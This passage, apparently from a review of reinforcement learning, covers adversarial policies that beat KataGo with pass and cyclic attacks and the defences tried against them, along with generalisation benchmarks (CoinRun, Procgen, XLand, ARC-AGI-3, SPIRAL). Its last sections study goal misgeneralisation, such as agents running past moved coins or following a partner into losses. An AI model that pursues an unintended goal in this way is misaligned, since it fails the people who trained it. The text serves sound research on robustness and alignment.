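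The last change is a curriculum. The adversary starts from random weights and would lose every game to the strongest KataGo, so it first plays an early, weak version from KataGo's published training history. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version. After it has beaten the strongest network playing without search, the researchers increase KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary learns even from games it loses because, like KataGo, it also learns to predict who will own each point at the end.

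The adversary's network is tiny. Evaluating a position takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's strongest network needs.

### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass, one after the other. Human players then agree which stones are doomed, remove them and count the score. Under computer rules, the program skips this agreement and counts the stones mostly as they lie, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it.

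The first adversary exploits this. It takes one corner and scatters a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo could easily capture the scattered stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The scattered stones prevent KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. KataGo would have won under human rules, but its pass was a blunder under the rules in use. It had trained under these rules among others, its input specified which rules applied, and the researchers had switched off its options for playing in a more human way.

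The weakness was easy to patch. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when every remaining move lay in territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. However, in positions where whichever player moves next loses stones, the patched KataGo has to move when it should pass.

### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

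The second adversary makes a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and rescue the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

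| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

These games were against KataGo without the patch, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%.

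Training the adversary used 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Most of the compute for training the adversary was used for KataGo's long searches during the training games. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on.

### Amateurs, experts and other programs

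According to the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. By that measure, the adversary would be by far the best Go player in the world, yet it loses to amateurs. A beginner who plays sensibly doesn't fall for the ring, and the adversary has few other ways to win. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. This is a clear case of non-transitivity and counts against the spinning-top claim that such cycles become rare among strong players.

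The adversary's loss to amateurs also rules out the possibility that it had simply found a more efficient way to become good at Go, because it would then have beaten them too.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but remarkable for such a weak player, especially since its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponents.

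People were more successful. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several strong programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The adversary had therefore discovered a general plan rather than a fixed sequence of moves that worked against only one network.

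### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and a network from May 2023 beat it in all 50 test games at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move.

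In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. They wanted a program that would not make blunders a person would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
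| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from a tenth round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

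By the time of these tests, KataGo's developer had raised the share of games started from seeded positions to a few tenths of a per cent and included more kinds of ring. Adapting the old adversary to the defended program took only 8% of the compute used for the defence.

In the *gift attack*, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones in a place where it would need to capture one back immediately. The rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked lost survives. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. The attack took 6% as much compute as training the victim, and it works less well when KataGo searches for longer.

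The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the attacks would succeed against the KataGo networks of late 2026.

Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training, starting from the undefended version. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries.

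The final KataGo was still vulnerable to the next adversary, which had used 26% as much compute in total. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. They started it from an early checkpoint that did not yet play the cyclic attack, to make it more likely to find a different kind of attack. It still found another cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the victim's compute.

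KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points. The team replaced it with a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate any part of the board to any other, and trained it on its own self-play games. It reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The adapted adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% at 512 visits.

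All three defences made attacks harder. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. The attacker still had the advantage in these experiments because each test ended with a new attack that the defender had no chance to respond to.

### Why the ring works

KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule, passing information from stone to stone, which would fail on large groups that form a loop. The vision transformer made the same mistake, even on boards as small as 11 by 11, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the mistake.

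The transformer and the vulnerable convolutional programs all learned by methods like AlphaZero's, so self-play is another possible cause of the weakness. Tesauro warned that a program that plays only itself may see a narrow set of positions. If neither side tries to surround a ring, nothing in training would correct a wrong judgement about rings. This explanation fits the finding that KataGo's response to the original attack could be fixed without weakening its general play. But the evidence is indirect, because no one in these studies trained a comparable Go program by another method. Tseng and colleagues name population training and DeepNash's method as candidates for such a test.

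Narrow experience cannot fully explain KataGo's failures either. After nine rounds, it had played many games with rings, yet it still failed when the ring was longer or the group inside it had a different shape. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes as a feature in their own right. The programs seem to learn each family of rings separately, which a person who understands the idea does not need to do.

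Wang and colleagues compared activations inside KataGo's network for two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on seeded positions had changed the same channels. So the network does react to the closing of a ring, at least in this example, and its error may lie in how it uses this information. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not edit these channels to see whether KataGo's moves would change.

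These explanations are compatible. Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned about rings, and the way its network represents groups may explain why later training did not carry over to new shapes.

### Query access, rare positions and longer searches

These adversaries played up to a million games against a program that never changed and could inspect its network at every move, which an ordinary opponent could not do. Timbers and colleagues accept that worst-case tests may matter less for an agent that outsiders can hardly probe.

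This access is realistic for KataGo, however, because anyone can download it. Private programs are not safe either, since an attack developed on a public program may transfer to them, as one did to FineArt. The robot experiments needed only the victim's actions, not its network. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained a network to imitate the victim while the adversary was learning, and this network can substitute for direct access. Wang and colleagues point out that this took tens of millions of steps in simulated control tasks and expect it to take more in Go.

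Bui and colleagues also found that retraining victims against their adversaries made the victims much more resistant to adversaries produced by other algorithms. This is a better result than the Go defences achieved, but the games were simpler.

KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before they did. The ring is rare enough to be a minor problem for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Once the attack was public, however, people could use it deliberately. Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins in 2026 came from securing territory, so they are not evidence about this attack.

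The objection that more search helps is partly right. Longer searches lowered the win rate of every attack in the table above that the researchers tested at several search levels, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. Search and adversarial training together therefore protected against that attack, but not against the adversary from the tenth round, which still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A ring may be captured only many moves ahead, and until the search gets that far, it relies on the same network that evaluates the ring as safe.

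### Starting positions that expose a football agent

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football with eleven players a side. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier agents by a large margin.

Samvelyan's method trains no opponent. It searches for starting positions in which TiZero plays worse than some other policy would. The comparison policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the simulator. For each position, the method estimates TiZero's *regret*:

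V(comparison policy, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the first team's average result against the second, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. If an earlier version scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero cannot score when it plays itself, the regret is 1.

The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by the area the ball is in. For each area and each comparison policy, it keeps the worst position for TiZero so far. It then shifts the players and the ball slightly, plays again for 128 steps (a full match has 3,000), and keeps the new position if the regret is higher. Making small changes to positions that were already bad for TiZero worked better than drawing new ones at random.

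In random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the comparison policies. In about 90% of the positions that the search kept, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The videos show several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passes to teammates who are clearly offside, where the comparison policy runs on and scores.
- It shoots into its own goal without pressure from an opponent.
- It shoots from a narrow angle when it could have moved to a better position.

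The 90% figure covers only positions that the method selected for being bad for TiZero, so it doesn't measure how often TiZero errs in a match. Each estimate also came from only four games, and a search that keeps the highest of many such noisy estimates will keep some positions where TiZero was merely unlucky. Because the method places the players freely, some of the positions may never occur in real play.

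One weakness is less open to these doubts. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend by blocking an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one example, an attacker walks the ball slowly past three of them and scores. An opponent could try that at any point in a normal match, without an unusual starting position.

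## Tests on levels and games not seen in training

Searches for an agent's weaknesses don't show how often it fails in ordinary new situations. Tests on new levels drawn at random do.

### Why Atari agents faced familiar levels

Atari games have a fixed set of levels, and researchers had no supply of new ones. In 2013 the open question was whether a network could learn from pixels at all, and every team could use the game score as a simple, common measure.

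Researchers continued to test agents on their training levels, which hid memorisation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that techniques against memorisation, routine in image recognition, bring no visible benefit in such tests. Reinforcement-learning researchers therefore rarely used them. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) adds that the small number of Atari games lets researchers tune an algorithm to those particular games.

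Some teams tried to make Atari less predictable, for example by playing videos in the background. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) considered such fixes superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical situations.

### The generalisation gap in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe and Klimov's team at OpenAI built so that agents could be trained and tested on different levels. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, and touching an obstacle ends the game. The coin is the only reward. Because it is always at the right end, researchers can't tell from these tests whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or just to run right. Later experiments moved the coin to find out. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make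 as many levels as they like.

One network trained on 500 levels solved 99.2% of them but only 80.3% of new levels. This difference of 18.9 percentage points is called the generalisation gap.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps and repeated each experiment five times with fresh levels. They compared the three-layer network from the 2015 Atari agent with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

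| Training levels | Atari network, training levels | Atari network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the deeper network was no better on new levels. Its advantage appeared only when the training levels were varied enough. A smaller gap between performance on training levels and new levels doesn't always mean better performance on new levels. The Atari network trained on 16,000 levels has a slightly smaller gap than the deeper network trained on 4,000, but its success rate on new levels is 8 percentage points lower.

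The team then tried several ways to discourage memorisation, using 500 training levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network, covered random rectangles of the screen, or rescaled the signals between layers (*batch normalisation*). Each method improved performance on new levels. Combining three helped only slightly more than using one, which suggests that they address the same cause. Making the agent take more random actions helped most, but those agents trained for twice as long as most of the others, so the ranking is uncertain.

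The number of levels an agent needs to train on depends heavily on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the nearby squares, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

### Sixteen games in Procgen

Procgen extends the idea to 16 games, including a harder version of CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game and put the scores on a common scale:

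normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum used to normalise scores is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, this agent scores 5 out of 10 because it collects the coin in half the levels. An agent that solves 67% of new levels scores 6.7, which gives a normalised score of (6.7 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.34.

Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, adding levels past a certain point also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual, since image classifiers generally do worse on their training data as the training set grows. The team argues that a large set contains levels of every difficulty, so the agent can learn skills on easy levels that it needs on hard ones. The earlier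 CoinRun study had found the same effect in a variant with many coins, where the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600.

In one experiment, researchers imitated Atari by presenting levels in a fixed order and letting the agent move on only after it completed the current one. The agent became competent on the first several levels of most games, but its performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the levels. They concluded that it had learned almost nothing general about the games. The experiment shows that a rising score on a fixed sequence of levels can't rule out memorisation, though it doesn't prove that the Atari agents had merely memorised their games.

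On the Procgen benchmark, bigger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, although one might expect them to memorise more. The older network used for Atari games almost completely failed to train.

These tests measure generalisation within one game, because the new levels have the same rules and goal. A 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), added four unseen games. It used them to test whether an entrant's learning algorithm worked on a new game, not whether an already trained agent could play it.

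Procgen also depends on programs that generate levels, which most real tasks lack. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replaced the generator with a network trained on recorded play to predict the next screen and the reward for each action. Their agents practised only inside this simulation, concentrating on starting points that led to higher rewards than the agent had predicted. The agents still did well on unseen levels of Procgen games.

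### XLand and new goals

In XLand, a simulated 3D world, the goal changes as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds each task from a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal is a logical formula such as "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The agent receives this formula as input and gets a reward for every moment the formula is true. Two-player games alone offer more than 10^37 combinations of goals.

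Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from, so the team chose training tasks based on what the agent could currently do. In one test without this selection, the agent scored about 65% lower on its weaker tasks.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining tasks and found that they were impossible, for instance because the agent had to make an opponent hold an object. They conclude that the agent takes part in every test task a person could solve. This is a weak criterion, because an agent counts as taking part if it earns reward in just one of a task's 900 steps. The agent's median score was 112% of the reference level, but the reference was the best mixture of agents trained so far, not perfect play.

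The 42 tasks that the team designed by hand are more informative. The agent could play capture the flag and hide-and-seek, although it had trained on neither. In one task it threw a slab that happened to land against the edge of a high platform, froze the slab in place and walked up it. But when a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and was trapped. The training landscapes never contained a pit without an exit, and the team suggests that the agent had learned to act as if it could not get stuck. The agent also failed to lure another player onto a particular floor, even though that player was programmed to follow it.

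Further training quickly fixed some of these failures. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent's reward rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum after about 30 minutes of practice on each task, while a new agent given the same practice earned 9%. The agent also learned to lure the follower in an easier version of that task. Its earlier training therefore helped even on tasks it could not solve at the first attempt.

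Putting the goal in the input also gives people some control over the agent. When the team changed the goal partway through 500 simple tasks, the agent scored almost as well as if it had started with the new goal. This control is limited to goals that people can write in XLand's formal language.

### Adapting within a few trials

A person who fails at a new game usually does better on the second try. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), to do the same. They added hidden rules to XLand. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube appears in their place.

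AdA gets several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. Between trials the world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights do not change during the test, so any improvement in later trials must come from what it remembers. On a task with misleading combinations, AdA first tried different pairs of objects. Once it had found the right pair, it fetched those objects more directly in later trials.

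AdA trained with at most six trials per task. With up to 13 trials on each of 1,000 held-out tasks, it improved on more than 80% of them. It stopped improving after 13 trials unless it had trained with more trials per task.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks, and both improved at a similar rate. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one where the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely arises in XLand.

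Bauer and colleagues varied several parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

- **Range of tasks:** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million. The difference was greatest for the larger network and for the tasks with the lowest scores.
- **Memory:** A plain recurrent network did not adapt. It needed *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network look up particular earlier moments.
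- **Size:** The largest network did worse than a much smaller one when trained from scratch. It did better when it spent the first part of training imitating a small, already trained network.

The first result extends Procgen's finding about varied levels to varied rules and goals. The other two show that variety alone was not enough, because the network also had to be able to use it.

### Self-play and mathematics in SPIRAL

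XLand's agents learned everything inside one simulator. Language models, networks trained on large amounts of text, allow a more ambitious test of whether skills learned in games transfer to quite different problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a trading game, then tested them on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The training included no problems from these subjects.

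One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It learns by policy gradient from the result of the game, after subtracting the average result for that game and side. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win, which scores 1, then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, because winning from the worse side is harder. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, and their test scores fell.

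The table gives average scores on eight tests. For comparison, the team also trained models to imitate 25,000 game records produced by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating game records | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
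| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all in "base" models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models, which had already had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. This suggests that part of what the base models learned from the games was how to give orderly answers. The game results also support this. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Across six different games, the self-play model won 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model without this game training.

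Orderly answers can't explain all of the gain on the reasoning tests, though, because models trained against a fixed opponent also had to produce valid moves but gained less than models trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues think self-play helps because the opponent keeps improving.

They also used another language model to label the reasoning in the games and the mathematics solutions. Working through a problem case by case appeared in about 72% of the late games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer but don't show that a habit learned in the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

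### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game, whereas SPIRAL was measured on familiar kinds of problem. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

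The score for each level compares the number of moves with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a run at five times the baseline. Suppose a model finishes only the first of five levels in every game and takes five times as many moves as a person. The first level has a weight of 1/15, so the model's total is 0.04 / 15, or 0.27%. A score below 1% can therefore include some completed levels, but only easy or badly played ones.

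All the leading models were at that level in March 2026, but they were far above it by the end of the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result on the foundation's standard setup, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the result on OpenAI's own setup. Two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026), cover the November scores on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score.

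| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

This is rapid progress on games designed to be new to the player, but it is unclear how much of it came from reinforcement learning, because the models in the table differ in text data, size and training methods. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing two versions of one model, with and without that training, on the same setup.

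The setup, which determines what a model remembers between moves, has a very large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points with the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better when it could keep its past reasoning and compress a long history. Such gains do not always carry over between games. With a setup built by outside researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

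Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt did not explain it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes preparation harder but not impossible.

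Methods that involve no learning can also solve some of the games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the situations it has visited and systematically tries promising actions. In an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

### Built-in structure or broader experience

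These results bear on a dispute about how to make agents more broadly capable. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaZero was not the blank slate its developers had described, because they had supplied the tree search, the rules and a network suited to a board. He concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to what designers build in.

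David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will not take agents beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. They accept that earlier game-playing agents learned in closed simulations with clearly defined rewards.

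CoinRun provides the clearest support for Silver and Sutton, because the gap between training and test performance nearly vanished as the number of training levels grew, with the network and algorithm unchanged. Training AdA on a larger pool of tasks had a similar effect on games with new rules. MuZero also weakens one of Marcus's examples, because it matched AlphaZero without using the game's rules in its search, although it still relied on tree search.

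Other results from the same experiments support Marcus's view. When agents trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels, changing only the network architecture raised the share of new levels they solved from 78% to 96%. AdA adapted only when its network used attention. These architectures are general-purpose, however, and contain no built-in knowledge of coins or spheres. The results show that structure matters, but not that designers must supply concepts such as objects or causes.

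Marcus sees more recent support in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this vindication of a long campaign for symbolic models of the world, but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The notes are good evidence that symbolic models help with unfamiliar games. They are weaker evidence for building such models into agents, because Astra wrote its own during play, and the published scores don't show whether that ability came from its design, human text or reinforcement learning.

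XLand is the hardest case for both sides. Its agents could handle a very wide range of new tasks, but they fell into chasms, which the training landscapes had never contained. Marcus could say that an agent with a built-in understanding of space would have stopped at the edge. Silver and Sutton could answer that the simulator was too narrow, since the real world has many chasms. Neither XLand study settles this, because the researchers didn't train any agents with such built-in knowledge or any outside the simulator.

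## Experiments on which goal an agent has learned

In CoinRun's standard levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" require the same actions and earn the same reward. The two goals require different actions only when researchers move the coin.

If the agent then dodges every obstacle but runs past the coin, that is goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Goal misgeneralisation differs from the problem of wrongly specified rewards, in which the agent scores well under a badly written rule, and from a failure of skill, in which the agent falls into a pit or gets stuck.

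*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on one goal can learn to pursue another. The proof concerns two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation, where the best policies for the second goal do very badly by the first in some situation outside training. A training method that may return any capable agent with the best training results could then return one that pursues the second goal. The proof establishes only that this is possible. Experiments are needed to find out which goal an agent learns, because that depends on what its network learns most easily.

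### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The team then trained more agents with the coin moved in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, even though running right still worked as well as seeking the coin in the other 98%. Moving it in a larger share of levels helped further.

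An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often the agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agent trained without any moved coins missed slightly less often than that, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network that had a memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. When they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

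The first agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's value function, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The policy and the value function had come to depend on different features of the level, even though training uses the value function to judge the policy's actions.

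### Cheese, keys and chests

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. Training with the cheese in varied positions around the corner helped only gradually as the region of possible positions grew, and the mouse relied on location until that region was quite large. The 2% result from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule about how much variation is enough.

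Another maze experiment tested whether an agent had learned to pursue a colour or a shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then faced a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the line blocked the way. This choice is hard to call a mistake, because training had not established whether the colour or the shape mattered.

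The keys-and-chests game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

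### An agent that follows its partner into losses

The researchers designed all these games to produce goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose unintentionally, in an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built to learn by watching others. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner.

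Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles but scored far worse than a player moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which loses much less reward than collecting one penalty after another.

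Better skills can therefore make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its world and an estimate of the reward. If the reward estimate is wrong, a better world model only helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Training on a few levels with a moved coin can correct an agent's goal, but the designers have to know that the coin's position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds such levels automatically.

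They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still score badly on the intended one. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let ε be how far the trained agent's average return may fall short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the unintended goal on every level and still stays within the allowed shortfall.

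Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, meaning the cheese is away from its usual corner, and training ends once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training could end with this mouse. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss is more than 0.45. Like the earlier proof, this shows only that training could produce such a mouse.

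The remedy is to train for the worst level instead of the average one. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible return there minus its own. The mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. On a level where the best return is 0.8 and the mouse gets nothing because the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is 0.8, however rare such levels are. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the same levels.

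In practice, a program called the adversary chooses the levels while the agent learns:

1. It draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture and estimates the agent's regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of limited size.
3. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the adversary updates their estimates.
4. In a more advanced version, called ACCEL, the adversary also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the results if the agent's regret is high.

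Samvelyan's search for positions that exposed the football agent TiZero used a similar idea, but on an agent whose training was over.

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the adversary uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the team also wrote a program that calculated the best return exactly. They tested both versions in three small maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the mixture.

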